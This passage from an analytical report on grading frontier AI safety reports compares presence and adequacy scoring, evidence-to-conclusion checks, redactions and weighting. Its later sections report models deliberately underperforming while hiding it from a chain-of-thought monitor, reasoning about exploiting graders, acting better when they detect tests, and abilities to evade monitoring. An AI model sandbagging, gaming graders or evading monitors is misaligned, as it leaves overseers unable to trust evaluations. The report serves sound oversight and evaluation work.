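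SaferAI's scale seems to measure how fully and firmly a company has stated a commitment, which is one part of quality, but not whether the commitment would work. One company might promise to pause if its model can shut down a national power grid without human help, and another if its model can help a beginner break into a small firm's network. If the two promises were equally detailed and firm, they could get the same score from SaferAI, even though the second company would act much earlier. The credibility criterion that Alaga and colleagues propose could distinguish them because it covers whether the threshold is justified.

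The same limit applies to Report B. Its 90% for cyber tests means that the report gives the tasks, scores, conditions and weaknesses, but the tests could still have been too easy to reveal a dangerous model.

### The case for each kind of score

Presence scoring has practical advantages. The AI Transparency Atlas showed that software can do much of the work cheaply, using a scale only slightly finer than yes or no. A developer that disputes a missing point can settle it by showing the grader the right page. A grader can also check whether a report mentions biological tests without being an expert in biology.

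Scoring adequacy takes more work than recording presence. SaferAI's researchers read over 100 pages of frameworks and wrote more than 100,000 words of reasoning and suggestions, or about 130 words per score. Even with a checklist for every criterion, they concede that reasonable graders might disagree about where to draw the line between a score of 25% and one of 50%. Alaga and colleagues add that some of their criteria require expertise in AI safety, which few people have. A developer with a poor adequacy grade can therefore claim that the grader misunderstood the subject.

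However, deciding whether required content is present can take much the same expertise as deciding whether it is good, so presence scores take little effort only when the content is easy to recognize. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index took a year to complete, although every indicator had a yes-or-no score. The AI agent that helped with the search sometimes returned material that looked relevant but wasn't, and the team often needed deep knowledge of the field to tell the difference.

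The strongest argument for adequacy scoring is that it catches empty statements. When a presence score is loosely worded, a developer has little reason to write more than Report A's four sentences, and a developer that knows the rubric could write them just to earn the score. Wan and colleagues found that disclosures like these earned credit under their own index, and they had to rewrite it.

The better method depends partly on how many reports there are to grade. For hundreds of models, a presence check may be the only practical option. There are far fewer frontier developers, and the difference between one reassuring sentence and a full account of a test matters a great deal to people who rely on their reports, so judging adequacy seems worth the extra work.

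### Combining presence and adequacy

Graders can combine methods. One simple combination is a presence gate, in which software or someone without special training first checks whether the content is there, and an expert then grades only the content that was found. The expert would grade four items for Report A and two for Report B.

If missing items count as zero, the final averages are still 25% and 45%, so the gate saves expert time without changing the result. It is more informative when the grader publishes presence and adequacy separately. A would have four of four items present, with an average adequacy of 25%, and B would have two of four present, with an average of 90% for those two. Readers could then see that A's items are inadequate and that B is missing half of its items, which the single averages don't show. The grader must never publish the 90% alone, because a developer could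 then raise its score by deleting its weakest sections.

A rubric can also define each adequacy level with a checklist, as STREAM does for partial and full credit. SaferAI's checklists describe what a criterion covers but don't tie particular items to the 25% or 50% level. The following invented levels for cyber tests show how a rubric could tie items to levels.

| Level | What the report must contain |
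|---|---|
| 25% | A statement that the developer tested for cyber risk, with its overall finding |
| 50% | All of the above, plus the name and score of each test |
| 75% | All of the above, plus the test conditions and a comparison with human experts or a danger threshold |
| 90% | All of the above, plus the tests' weaknesses and the results that would have changed the conclusion |

Two graders using this list would probably both give 25% to Report A's sentence on cyber tests. Reports that skip a step are harder to grade. A developer might discuss the weaknesses of its tests in detail but forget to say how many attempts the model had. Under a strict reading, its report would get only 50%. STREAM avoids this problem by giving full credit for "all or most" of its longer list, though graders can disagree about what "most" means.

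The number of levels also affects the scores. With three levels worth 0%, 50% and 100%, a grader might give A partial credit on all four criteria, and B full credit on two and none on the other two, so both reports would score 50%. The three-level scale is easier to apply, but it misses the difference between the reports that the seven-level scale shows.

Checklists can be unfair to a developer that achieves a goal by a method the checklist doesn't include. On some criteria, SaferAI addresses this by scoring alternative methods separately and counting only the highest score. For example, a company whose own evaluations are weak can still get full marks if it asks outside organizations to run rigorous ones.

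Finally, graders can use separate criteria for presence, quality and practice. The Future of Life Institute does this for whistleblowing, with one indicator for how openly a company publishes its policy, another for how good the policy is and a third for how the company treats people who raise concerns. Meta's assessment shows why the third is useful. The panel described the quality scores for Meta's whistleblowing policy as reasonable, but found that the company undermined the policy by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which restricts public criticism of Meta.

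## Checking whether the reported evidence supports the safety conclusion

A report can contain every required result and still not show why those results justify its conclusion. Suppose Report B, whose cyber section earned 90% for adequacy, states that the model completed 14 of 20 hacking tasks and concludes that the model poses no serious cyber risk. A reader still can't tell why 14 is a safe score, or whether the developer would have reached the same conclusion if the model had completed 19.

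To check the conclusion, a grader needs the result and the threshold, meaning the score or finding that the developer would treat as dangerous. The grader also needs to know how hard the developer tried to get the model's best performance, how human experts do on the same test, and why the test result is evidence about real harm. The developer should also say what would have changed its conclusion. This can differ from the threshold, because a threshold usually applies to one test and the conclusion may depend on several.

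### Stein-Perlman's criticism in 2025

In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman argued that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually didn't explain why their results, which often looked strong, meant that their models were safe.

Stein-Perlman's biological example was OpenAI's o3. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats, which implied that they could not yet do so. It reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. OpenAI described one as reaching saturation, meaning that o3 scored too high for the test to measure further progress. On the other three, o3 matched or beat human experts. Stein-Perlman thought these results suggested dangerous capabilities, if anything, and OpenAI did not explain why it concluded otherwise.

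OpenAI also concluded that its models lacked dangerous cyber capabilities, partly because they could not "sufficiently succeed" in professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking exercises where the goal is to find hidden text. Yet its Deep Research system scored 70% on these challenges, and OpenAI didn't say what score would have been sufficient.

Stein-Perlman criticized companies' safety reports even when he thought their models were not dangerous. He thought Google DeepMind's cyber scores were low enough to suggest that its models were not dangerous, but he criticized the company for omitting its thresholds. Meta ruled out dangerous cyber capabilities because its model did poorly on tests, but when other researchers repeated the tests with a better setup, performance on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman believes that Meta's model was not dangerous but that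 the company's reasoning was wrong. A grader who checks reasoning should mark Meta down even if its conclusion was correct. Stein-Perlman published more analysis of this kind on AI Safety Claims.

OpenAI could have defended its conclusion about o3 by arguing that high scores on biological tests are less informative than low ones. Ho and Berg (2025) found this when they examined the biological testing of eight companies in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. A model that fails written questions about virology probably adds little risk, but one that beats experts on them might still be unable to help an amateur, who would also need hands-on laboratory skill and access to equipment. Stein-Perlman's complaint was that OpenAI's report did not make this argument.

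Ho and Berg also think Anthropic was largely justified in adding protections to Claude Opus 4 when it could not rule out that the model would help people make weapons. It takes much less evidence to conclude that a danger is possible than to rule it out, so graders should ask for more evidence when a developer's conclusion is reassuring.

### How the setup changes the score

Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for getting a model to perform at its best, which includes writing good prompts, supplying tools and allowing several attempts. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, but the score rose to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to give the model multiple attempts. If the danger threshold had been 0.5, the recalculation would have changed the model's classification from safe to dangerous.

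Stein-Perlman gives another example of poor elicitation, from part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Anthropic reported 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for its successor, Sonnet 3.7, but METR had already gotten 0.51 with Sonnet 3.6. Anthropic cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman's examples show that poor elicitation can affect a score by more than the difference between two generations of a model, but not how common the problem is, because he admits that he cherry-picked them.

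The format of the questions can also affect whether a test shows improvement. OpenAI gave o3 a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the earlier o1. SecureBio, which created the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the improvement may not have shown up in the easier format because both models had reached its ceiling.

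Some thresholds are also hard to interpret. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic ran an experiment on planning to acquire bioweapons, in which people using only the internet scored 25%. Anthropic set its threshold for significant additional risk at five times that baseline. Ho and Berg point out that this appears to require a score of 125%, which is possible only if the scale goes above 100%, and Anthropic did not say whether it does. Graders would still give Anthropic the point if their rubric required only that the developer state a threshold.

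### What the STREAM study found

The STREAM study checked whether three reports gave readers the details they need to answer questions like these. Its 28 criteria cover the test's relevance to a threat, its construction and grading, elicitation, the model's performance, the human or other baseline, and the interpretation of the results. The interpretation criteria apply once to the whole report and concern whether the developer connects its conclusions to the evidence, says what would have proved them wrong, and predicts how models will perform in the near future. They also cover how long staff had to interpret the results before release and whether anyone notably disagreed.

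For most tests, two of the three authors separately scored every applicable criterion, recording the relevant passages and their reasons. All three then met to settle disagreements, deciding a few cases by majority vote. Only one of them did the initial scoring of the Gemini 2.5 Pro report. The authors sent their judgments to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finalizing the scores. Reed and colleagues had all helped write STREAM, so they knew how its criteria were meant to work, but their study does not independently check whether those are the right criteria.

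No test in the Gemini report met more than 5 of its 19 applicable criteria, even counting those it only partly met. The highest count for any test in the Claude 4 report was 11 of 23, compared with 11 of 20 for the laboratory protocols test in the o3 report.

Reed and colleagues then took the best score that any test in any of the reports had earned on each criterion. This composite fully met only eight of the 23 criteria and partly met another eight. Developers could still improve a good deal by copying one another.

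None of the reports met the remaining seven criteria, including some of the most important for checking a conclusion. No developer gave full details of its elicitation or a concrete set of results that would have reversed its conclusion. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests but did not say directly how the results would combine to change its decision. Because the science is uncertain, Reed and colleagues would accept an indicative set of results that the developer could revise later, instead of binding thresholds.

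Three reports from spring 2025 can't show how well developers justify their conclusions in general. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined a wider sample of 20 evaluation reports, published by developers and outside organizations from 2023 to 2025. It scored each report from 0 to 2 on several features, including whether the report justified its methods and whether it stated its assumptions, such as how a test relates to real-world outcomes. Eighteen reports gave at least some justification for their methods, but only 12 stated any assumptions, and none did so comprehensively.

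Both studies grade what evaluators report, not whether their arguments are good. Under Staufer and colleagues' scoring, an evaluator could get full marks for its review process by disclosing that nobody had reviewed the work and explaining why.

### Have the 2026 system cards answered the criticism?

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra provides much of the information needed for this check in biology. OpenAI uses four tests to decide whether a model reaches its "High" level, at which it could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. For each test, OpenAI gives a threshold and explains how it used human experts to set that threshold. For example, the threshold for the open-ended protocol test is the 80th percentile among 19 scientists with PhDs. OpenAI also uses the harder format of the virology test.

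| Test | Danger threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Open-ended protocol questions | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

The last column adjusts for refusals, because a model that refuses a question may know the answer. Astra exceeds the threshold on two tests without the adjustment and on three with it. OpenAI concludes from these three results that it should treat Astra as High, and adds that wet-lab studies might change this conclusion. Readers in 2025 had no comparable explanation for o3. But OpenAI doesn't say on how many tests a model must exceed the threshold to be treated as High, so it is unclear whether two would have led to the same decision.

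OpenAI's more reassuring conclusion is that Astra does not reach "Critical" in biology, the level at which a model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. Astra stayed on the safe side of the threshold on all four tests for this level. OpenAI describes each test as a stand-in for a more dangerous ability, and for three of them it explains how the test falls short of the real threat. One, for instance, uses viruses that infect only bacteria. OpenAI says that thresholds for these three tests were difficult to set and that it drew on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Other specialists may think these thresholds are too high, but OpenAI gives numbers and reasons that they can dispute.

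OpenAI explains less about AI self-improvement, where it concludes that Astra doesn't reach High. Astra fixed 78.05% of the bugs in a test based on OpenAI's own research experiments. OpenAI writes that this is below its threshold but doesn't give the threshold in the text. Readers of that passage have much the same problem Stein-Perlman had with Deep Research's 70%.

OpenAI defines Critical cybersecurity capability in words, and a model can qualify by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. Astra broke into a browser and an operating system. In Irregular's tests, it also successfully attacked mobile phones and cloud databases, though none of those targets were fully hardened. OpenAI doesn't explain how these systems amount to "many". This gap seems less serious than the one on self-improvement because OpenAI chose the more cautious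 verdict here.

A grader who read only the capability results would miss a monitoring finding that weakens the card's reassuring verdicts. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide what it was doing. A monitor reading Astra's chain of thought flagged fewer than 11% of the questions Astra deliberately missed, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that secretly underperformed. Astra was following instructions, so the result isn't evidence that it deliberately underperformed in the biology tests. But a low score is weaker evidence of low ability when the developer probably wouldn't notice deliberate failure.

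Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, came out two days before OpenAI's. Anthropic judges, "with some uncertainty", that the model could help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

Anthropic's treatment of a test on political influence campaigns is harder to grade. A version of the model without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people. Those are fair reasons to doubt a high score. However, if Anthropic would have accepted a low score as reassuring, the test could only have supported a reassuring conclusion. Anthropic would need to say what evidence of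 manipulation it would accept.

### Conclusions based on another model

Developers also argue that a new model is safe because it is no more capable than an older one they have already assessed. Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 notes that the model doesn't advance the company's capability frontier. Its July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compares that model with Fable 5, which Anthropic had judged to pose very low alignment risk, meaning risk from a model's own harmful actions. Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed no new concerning properties.

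This saves repeating expensive tests, but it works only if the new model is no more capable in any way that affects the risk. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, questions that assumption for another model. Anthropic did not write a new Risk Report for Opus 4.8, on the grounds that the model did not advance beyond Mythos Preview. Yet Opus 4.8 did better than Mythos Preview on two chemical and biological tests, and Anthropic discounted those results.

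The older verdict must also still be valid. In the September card, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. A grader who accepted the comparison between Opus 5 and Fable 5 in July should therefore check it again.

The LessWrong critique argues more broadly that the Opus 4.8 card states some of its alignment verdicts more confidently than the methods justify. In about 0.1% of training episodes, the model wrote in its chain of thought about satisfying the grader in ways that departed from the task's intent. Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity in a sample of episodes. About 5% showed signs that the model was representing the idea of being graded, and about 0.5% showed signs that it was trying to exploit the grader. This suggests that reading the chain of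 thought catches only part of the behavior. The comparison is loose, though, because Anthropic warns that the 0.5% figure depends on how it worded its prompt and includes cases it considers harmless.

The model may also behave better when it recognizes a test. Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns it associates with that recognition and saw moderate increases in cooperation with misuse and in unprompted deception. But suppressing a meaningless pattern sometimes reduced the model's mentions of being tested about as much, so it is hard to tell what caused the change in behavior. Another objection in the critique is that closely related models did much of the judging and may share blind spots.

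It does not claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe, and it praises Anthropic's thoroughness. Most of these objections were possible only because Anthropic published the figures. A rubric should therefore give credit for disclosing a weakness and separately score whether the safety conclusion accounts for it. With a single combined score, Anthropic might have scored higher by omitting the weaknesses.

### Turning the judgments into criteria

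The following invented criteria show how a grader could check the link between evidence and conclusion.

| Criterion | Earns the point | Doesn't earn the point |
|---|---|---|
| States the danger threshold | "We treat 16 of 20 tasks as dangerous" | "The model stayed below our threshold" |
| Gives a result that readers can compare with the threshold | "The model completed 14 of 20 tasks" | "The model did better than its predecessor" |
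| Describes the elicitation | The model version, tools, safeguards and number of attempts | "We tested the model extensively" |
| Gives a human baseline, or explains why none is suitable | Experts' scores, with who they were and how they took the test | Scores for the developer's earlier models only |
| Explains the inference from result to risk | The step toward harm that the test represents, and what it leaves out | "These results indicate low risk" |
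| States what result would have led to a different decision | "At 16 of 20, we would have delayed release" | Separate thresholds for several tests, with no rule for combining them |

Report B would earn 2 out of 6 points, for its result and its elicitation. Suppose the developer added that it would have delayed release if the model had completed 16 of the 20 tasks, the average score of ten professional security testers who had the same tools and time. Report B would then earn 5 out of 6, lacking only an explanation of what the results on hacking tasks imply about real attacks.

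However, a developer could choose 16 after seeing that its model scored 14. Graders using STREAM therefore check whether the developer registered its conditions in advance. Graders should also check whether a threshold has changed since the last model. Before assessing Opus 4.8, Anthropic reworded CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic described the change as a clarification, but *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that the new wording made the threshold harder to reach. A grader could compare the two versions and withhold the point if the developer doesn't say how the model would have fared under the old one.

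Graders could reasonably require all six points before accepting a conclusion that a model is safe. They could require fewer when a developer decides to treat its model as dangerous, since being wrong would mostly cause the developer expense and inconvenience. Applying the same standard to both would discourage precautions like the ones Anthropic took with Opus 4.

### When graders need expert reviewers

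A grader can use these criteria to check that a developer has given its reasons, but deciding whether 16 of 20 is the right threshold requires knowing how cyberattacks work. Elicitation can be just as hard to judge. In *Claude Opus 5*, a review of that model's system card, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disputes what Anthropic inferred from some failed experiments. The model had sat idle for eight hours of a 24-hour study that cost $10,000. Mowshowitz argues that no smart user would have let that happen, so the failure is weak evidence of what the model could do with better supervision. Anthropic could have earned full marks for elicitation by describing the whole setup, but that would not have settled the disagreement.

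Expert reviewers can assess a safety argument as a whole. In a pilot, Anthropic (2025) published a risk report on whether Claude Opus 4 might cause catastrophic harm through misaligned actions. It also published reviews of the report by METR and Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing team, so readers could see what specialists thought of the argument.

Testing a model for a developer is different from reviewing the developer's conclusion. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra and found abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but the institute had limited time and made no claim about how easy the model is to monitor overall. A rubric that gives a point for "external evaluation" would give the institute's tests and METR's review the same credit. A better rubric would record what the outside evaluators examined, how much access and time they had, and whether they agreed with the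 developer's conclusion.

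## Scoring redacted, withheld and privately shared content

Suppose a safety report contains nothing on biological risk. The developer may never have run any tests, or may have run them and left them out of the report. It may also have removed the results because they would help someone build a weapon, or shared them only with a regulator or an outside evaluator. A grader who has only the published report can't distinguish these cases and will probably give a zero in each, whether the developer was careless or cautious.

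The Future of Life Institute, which admits that it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice, chose indicators on which it could find meaningful differences between companies. It leaves out investment in protecting model weights and looks instead at how companies assess the cybersecurity risks of their models. This avoids guesswork, but it means that how well a company protects its weights doesn't affect its score in the index, even though a thief with the weights could run the model without the developer's safeguards.

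One of Wan and colleagues' indicators scores whether a developer discloses the security measures it uses to prevent theft or unauthorized release of the weights. Their index measures openness, so a company that publishes nothing about these measures deserves a zero, however good its security is. The Future of Life Institute is trying to grade safety practices, so a zero there could be wrong if the company has good security it hasn't disclosed.

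### Five codes for an item

Graders can keep more of this information by recording why an item is missing. Five codes cover most cases.

| Code | When to use it | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed | The content is in the published evidence | Full credit, or the item's adequacy grade |
| Withheld with a reason | The developer marks the gap and explains it | Zero at the low end of a range, full credit at the high end |
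| Withheld without a reason | The developer evidently has the content but neither publishes it nor explains why | Zero |
| Absent | Nothing suggests that the content exists | Zero |
| Not applicable | The criterion doesn't fit this developer or model | Leaves the total |

An item withheld without a reason scores the same as an absent one, but readers can see from the code that the developer has the information. For example, OpenAI left the threshold out of its text on Astra's self-improvement test. OpenAI must have had a number, so unless it appears in a chart, the right code is "withheld without a reason". A reader can then ask OpenAI for the number, whereas with an absent item the reader would first have to ask whether the developer had done the work.

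"Not applicable" also needs evidence, or developers could use it to excuse any gap. In 2024, several companies told the Foundation Model Transparency Index that they used no human labor to create training data. A grader can drop a question about how these companies pay such workers only because they explicitly said they used none.

Giving points for such items creates a different problem, because a system can earn credit for a safeguard it doesn't have. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) grades how well developers have engineered AI agents, rating each capability from 0 to 3. Under its first rules, an agent that couldn't take any consequential actions got a 2 for controlling them. The next version uses "not applicable" instead.

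### Twenty items and three possible scores

Suppose a rubric has 20 yes-or-no items. A developer discloses 12, redacts five with reasons and provides nothing on the other three. Its score depends on how the grader scores the five redactions.

| Treatment of the five redactions | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as zero | 12 ÷ 20 | 60% |
| Exclude them | 12 ÷ 15 | 80% |
| Count them as satisfied | 17 ÷ 20 | 85% |

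The 60% accurately measures what the public can read. But a developer that published the same 12 items and omitted the other eight without saying so would also score 60%, so the first developer gets no credit for marking and explaining its redactions.

Excluding redacted items from the score assumes that they would earn points at the same rate as everything else. The developer earned 12 of the 15 points that the grader could check, or 80%. Its score would still be 80%, or 16 out of 20, if it earned four of the five hidden points. But there is little reason to expect the rates to match, because the developer chose what to redact. In an extreme case, a developer could absurdly score 100% by disclosing one item and redacting the other 19. Exclusion also lets developers protect their scores with vague redactions.

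The score is best reported as a range, from 60% if none of the redacted passages would satisfy the rubric to 85% if all of them would. The three absent items score zero in both cases because nothing suggests that the full report covers them.

This range describes the unredacted report. A range for the developer's safety practices would have to go up to 100%, because the developer might have done the work behind the absent items without writing it up. A grader should therefore say whether the range describes the report or the practices.

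Naik and colleagues also report ranges. When they can't check a requirement, they report the agent's level both as if it had failed the requirement and with the requirement left out, and use the lower level as the headline. They did this for 12 of the 30 agents they assessed, because the language models judging them hadn't seen the necessary files. A scorecard could likewise print 60% as the headline with the full range beside it.

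Companies are harder to rank when their scores are ranges. A competitor that scores 70% with no redactions has published more than the developer in the example, but the developer's unredacted report may be more complete. A single ranking can't reflect both, so the scorecard could rank companies on what they have published and show separately how much each has withheld.

### What the law lets developers redact

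SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) allows developers to redact the documents they publish to comply with the law. A redaction must be necessary to protect the developer's trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. The published version must describe the character of the redaction and justify it, as far as the concern behind the redaction allows. The developer must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

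Graders could use this rule to decide what counts as an adequate explanation for missing content. "Redacted for security" gives a reason but doesn't describe what is missing. "We removed two paragraphs on where we store model weights, because they would help an attacker" does both, so the grader can match the gap to a criterion. Outsiders will still find some reasons hard to assess, especially trade secrets. Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025) reported that companies themselves were unsure how to protect their trade secrets while complying.

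SB 53 also requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they secure unreleased model weights, a subject the Future of Life Institute leaves out. But developers have an obvious legal ground for redacting the details.

Developers can lawfully leave out a great deal without redacting anything. The transparency report for a new model needs only summaries of the developer's catastrophic risk assessments and their results. A developer that writes a very short summary therefore has no redactions to explain. The confidential reports on internal use are exempt from California's public records law, so graders can't obtain them by asking the state.

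Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice give the AI Office their full model reports, but publish summaries only when necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They can leave out of the summaries any details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. A developer could therefore follow the Code completely and still publish a summary that fails many of a grader's criteria.

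### What METR found behind Anthropic's redactions

An outside reviewer with access to the full document can judge redactions that the public can't. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted version of its report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might contribute to a catastrophe through its own harmful actions. That version included five passages missing from the public one.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assesses the redactions on four criteria:

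- the general nature and scope of what Anthropic removed
- whether METR agreed with the reasons that Anthropic gave publicly
- whether the redactions struck a reasonable balance between the company's interests and society's interest in transparency
- whether any hidden passage was material to METR's disagreements with the report

Anthropic attributed four of the redactions to intellectual property and the fifth to public safety. METR mostly accepted these reasons, but it found that one of the four passages was commercially sensitive and contained no intellectual property, and it would have added operational security as a reason for the fifth. It thought that publishing any of the passages would do Anthropic some harm without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk, though some information in one of them could have been published with little harm. The redacted material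 did not greatly influence METR's conclusions. METR (2025) had similarly found the redactions in Anthropic's pilot risk report justified on balance.

Some information that Anthropic never put in the report made more difference. Anthropic privately answered more than two dozen questions from METR, which did not review whether those answers should have been public. One subject was whether Anthropic's training tasks gave the model incentives to seek power. METR had called the lack of information on this a significant issue but downgraded it to minor after Anthropic shared more results.

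Anthropic also told METR about methodological problems in its tests of whether Opus 4.6 could secretly complete a suspicious side task while doing ordinary work. The model was probably worse at this than the published results suggested. METR became slightly less worried about this ability, but thought it slightly more likely that Anthropic's other experiments had undetected problems.

A count of redactions misses all of this, and it would also have missed the main problem METR found in another Anthropic document, the section on automated research in the February 2026 Risk Report. That section had no redactions for METR to comment on, but METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic relied substantially on evidence it had not published. Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 employees on whether Opus 4.6 could soon replace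 an entry-level researcher.

Anthropic wrote that no survey participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from private correspondence that one of the 16 participants had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a blank as a "no". METR (2026) listed this as a significant issue and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the report. It expected Anthropic to correct the description of the survey.

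### Credit for an outside review

A public rubric could make this kind of review a separate criterion. A developer might earn one point if a named outsider read the unredacted report and published an opinion on the redactions. It might earn another if the reviewer also considered whether the developer should have published other evidence. METR did not consider this in either of its 2026 reviews.

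Graders shouldn't use such a review to change the five redacted items in the earlier example to "disclosed", because METR looked at whether the hidden passages mattered to its own conclusions. A passage could be unimportant to METR and still lack what a rubric requires. If a reviewer did check the five passages against the rubric and found that four satisfied it, the grader could publish both the 60% score from public evidence and the 80% score with the reviewer's confirmation.

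The reviewer's terms also matter. Under its nondisclosure agreement with METR, Anthropic could redact METR's review of the automated research section or veto its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the review METR published was critical. Anthropic also allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, so people could have noticed if none appeared. METR wants to limit the company's control to redactions in future. Until that happens, graders should record any veto power next to the credit, because a developer with a veto could let only favorable reviews be published.

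Some statements about redactions are much shorter. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers four developers, METR states in one sentence that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where the report notes otherwise. Sato, a METR staff member, gave more detail about the redactions in another METR report, which involved OpenAI. He listed the kinds of material removed, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and wrote that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone. Both statements reassure readers who trust METR, but Sato's list is more useful to a grader because it shows which criteria the missing material might have satisfied.

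Many reports won't qualify for this credit. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, had the authority to request an outside review of the August 2026 Risk Report, but Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so.

### Should private sharing earn points?

Developers often share information with a government or an evaluator that publishes nothing about it. The case for giving credit for private sharing is that secrecy is sometimes the responsible choice. A developer that discovers how its model could help make a virus more dangerous should probably tell officials and keep the method out of its system card. If graders treat that as a failure to disclose, they pressure the developer to publish something harmful. Private recipients can also ask follow-up questions, which can reveal a lot, as METR's exchanges with Anthropic show.

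However, readers can't check what a developer has shared. A developer can easily write "We gave our full results to a government institute", but readers still won't know what the results were, whether anyone at the institute studied them, or whether the institute objected. If that sentence earned full marks, the developer would score as well as one that published its results for critics to examine. Reviewers who see private evidence may also disagree with the developer. METR saw Anthropic's private evidence on automated research and still thought the report failed to support its conclusion.

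Giving credit for private sharing also does little to distinguish developers when the law requires it. For instance, any large developer that obeyed SB 53 would earn a point for sending California its reports on internal use.

Existing scorecards give credit for contact with governments without treating the private content as public. The Foundation Model Transparency Index has an indicator for whether a developer coordinates evaluation with government bodies after release. The Future of Life Institute considers companies' commitments and track records on reporting serious incidents to governments. This approach seems right for safety reports too. A developer could earn a point for sharing its full results if the recipient publicly confirms what it received, but the results would still count as "withheld".

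An Illinois law could make such confirmation more common. From 2028, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither side can have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor must have access to unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act, though the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no notes.

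The act's redaction rules closely match California's, and the auditor checks whether the developer follows them. Graders could therefore learn from an audit report whether a developer's redactions were lawful, which they can't learn from the developer's own explanation. The developer has to publish the audit report within 30 days of receiving it but can redact parts of it.

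## Weighting criteria and combining scores

After scoring the criteria, a grader has to decide how much each one counts toward the result. The usual method is a weighted average, which multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the products:

$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i s_i$$

Here *n* is the number of criteria, *s<sub>i</sub>* is the score on criterion *i*, and *w<sub>i</sub>* is its weight. The weights add up to 1.

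Reports A and B show how much the weights can matter. With equal weights, A averaged 25% for adequacy and B averaged 45%. Suppose another grader worries mostly about the largest disasters and gives 45% to biological tests, 35% to loss-of-control tests, and 10% each to cyber tests and external testing. A still scores 25%, because it earned 25% on every criterion. B earned 90% on cyber and external testing and nothing on the other two, so its score falls to 18%:

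$$0.45 \times 0 + 0.35 \times 0 + 0.10 \times 90 + 0.10 \times 90 = 18$$

B scores higher than A only if cyber and external testing together make up more than about 28% of the total weight (25 ÷ 90). Reasonable people could choose weights above or below that threshold.

The weights in a weighted average set how many points on one criterion make up for a point lost on another, which is different from how important each criterion is. Under the second grader's weights, a developer that loses 10 points on biology can make up for it by gaining 45 points on cyber. The OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre make this point about weights in their *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a standard guide to building indices. A grader who would never accept such a trade should not use a weighted average for those two criteria.

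### Weights hidden in the structure

Equal weights can still favor some topics, because a topic's share of the total score depends on how many criteria the grader divides it into. The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives one point to each of its 100 indicators. Two of them cover outside evaluators, so that topic accounts for 2% of the total. If Wan and colleagues had split it into four indicators, it would account for about 4%, even if they thought it no more important.

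The Future of Life Institute weights its six domains equally, so each makes up one sixth of a company's overall grade. But the domains contain different numbers of indicators. The last column below shows each indicator's share of the overall grade if each domain's sixth is split evenly among its indicators.

| Domain | Indicators | Average share of the overall grade |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | 2.8% each |
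| Current Harms | 9 | 1.9% each |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | 4.2% each |
| Existential Safety | 4 | 4.2% each |
| Governance and Accountability | 4 | 4.2% each |
| Information Sharing | 10 | 1.7% each |

On these figures, a company's legal structure counts for more than its tests for dangerous capabilities. If all 37 indicators counted equally, Information Sharing would make up 27% of the grade and Safety Frameworks 11%. The institute added two indicators to Current Harms for the Summer 2026 edition, which lowered the average weight of each indicator in that category from 2.4% to 1.9% of the grade.

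The real shares are unknown because the institute lets each reviewer choose the weights within a domain. It acknowledges a tension between this freedom and keeping the grades consistent. Not every reviewer grades every domain, and a reviewer has more than twice as much influence in a domain with three reviewers as in one with seven.

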